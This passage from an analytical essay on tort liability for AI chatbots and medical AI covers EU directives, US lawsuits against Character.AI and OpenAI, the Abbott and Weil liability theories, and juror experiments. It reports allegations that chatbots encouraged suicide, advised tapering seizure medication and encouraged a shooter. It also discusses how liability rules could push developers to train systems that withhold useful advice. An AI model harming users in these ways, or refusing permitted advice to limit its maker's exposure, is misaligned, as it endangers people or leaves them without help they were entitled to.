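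If the Directive applies, a company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability. A sentence telling users not to rely on a chatbot for health questions might still affect how much safety they can expect, though perhaps not by much if the company knows that many of them ask such questions.

Some EU countries haven't yet passed the laws needed to implement the directive. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished the necessary legislation (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five with no known progress. National laws also differ on the development-risk defence, which Finland will continue to exclude. Germany passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's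 *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). One private party generally can't sue another under a directive until national law implements it, so an Austrian user might have to rely on older rules in the meantime.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. Once a claimant had shown that a company was at fault, the directive would have let courts presume in some cases that the fault caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

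The European Parliament argued about reviving it in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. But most of the Act sets out what companies must do to make their systems safe, and it doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation.

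The liability rules have a clearer gap when it comes to testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes a growing debate over who is responsible when AI agents cause harm before commercial release. Under the new product rules, a maker can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers development and testing.

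### The chatbot cases in the United States

American courts have not yet settled which standard applies to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son talked with one of its characters for months and then killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

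The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence and strict product liability. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in mid-October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

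Two of the medical cases resemble the bromide case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents allege ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor alleges ChatGPT's advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. These are one side's allegations. If transcripts exist, the courts will have the evidence that the bromide patient's doctors lacked.

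In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's answer that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The first claim is hard to judge in hindsight, because remarks that look like obvious warnings after a shooting may be common among harmless users.

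Lawmakers have proposed both stricter and looser liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how those systems work. Under a California law in effect since January 2026, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

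### A reasonable computer or a strict rule

The law professor Ryan Abbott argued for negligence in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). If a company shows that its computer is safer than a reasonable person at a job such as driving, Abbott would judge the computer's accidents as if a person had caused them, based on what it did rather than how it was designed. He worried that holding machines to strict liability, but people only to negligence, would discourage companies from replacing dangerous drivers. Once computers are clearly safer, he would hold people to the computer's standard as well.

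Machines make different mistakes from people. The hospital's AI, for example, missed a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. If a court compares the AI with a doctor on that scan alone, the hospital pays for the AI's unusual errors and gets no credit for the cancers that only the AI finds. Comparing their overall records instead leaves the patient's family with no compensation for a mistake that a doctor would probably have avoided.

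Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). To win a negligence case, a claimant usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. With advanced AI, there may be no known precaution that would have worked, and the careful choice may have been not to release the system. A strictly liable developer has to consider that option even if no court could have said what it should do.

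No company could pay for a catastrophe, so Weil would add punitive damages to smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, an expected loss of $1 million, and a 1% chance of a minor failure from the same fault. To make the developer bear the full risk in advance, a court would have to add $1 million / 0.01 = $100 million to the damages for the minor failure.

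Setting these damages requires a forecast. A court that overestimated the chance of catastrophe tenfold would set them at $1 billion, and a jury that had just heard about a frightening failure might well overestimate it. Bankruptcy is another problem, because a company that owes more than it owns has little reason to fear owing still more. For this reason, Weil also supports compulsory insurance.

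Strict liability also suits advice less well than explosives. Suppose an AI system's developer had to pay $5 million for every death that followed the system's recommendations. Each recommendation of the bypass operation, which has an 8% risk of death, would cost the developer $400,000 on average. The developer would owe nothing to patients who stayed in pain because the system only told them to ask somebody else. Unless patients paid for the benefits, the developer would do best to train the system to give no useful advice. Requiring proof that the advice was defective reduces this problem, but only because the court goes back to asking whether the advice was reasonable.

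### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how jurors might treat AI advice in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient then suffered harm.

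When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who followed it fared better than physicians who rejected it. When the AI recommended something unusual, physicians who rejected it and gave standard care had no similar protection. Legal scholars had expected standard care to be the safer choice whatever the AI advised. The participants seem to have treated the AI's recommendation as some evidence of what a reasonable doctor would do.

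Every patient in the experiment was harmed, so the results can't show how much the harm itself affected the verdicts. The participants also read a short summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another.

In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient if the radiologist hadn't used AI. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

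A jury sees the one alert that proved right but none of the false alerts that radiologists were right to set aside. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling participants the AI's error rate made them less likely to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with it. Unlike a general warning about hindsight, an error rate helps jurors work out how the alert looked at the time. If jurors aren't told the error rate, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow every alert, including the false ones.

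### Paying without having been wrong

A court can decide that someone should bear a loss without deciding that they chose wrongly. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, since casting off might have wrecked the ship. The shipowner still had to pay $500 for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

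Under strict liability, a developer could owe compensation even for the best answer anyone could have given. Legislators may choose this rule because developers can insure against injuries more easily than users can, or because it gives developers a reason to look for safer designs. Neither reason implies that the answer deserved a low rating.

Escaping liability also does not show that an output was good. Negligence law requires damage as well as carelessness, so people usually cannot sue over reckless advice that happened to work. Even after a loss, the person who followed the advice may never learn what was wrong with it, may not think the loss worth a lawsuit, or may settle before a court rules. If a developer trained a model to minimise legal payouts, the model would learn to avoid harms that people can trace and prove, but the training would not reward good advice if nobody could sue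 over its absence.
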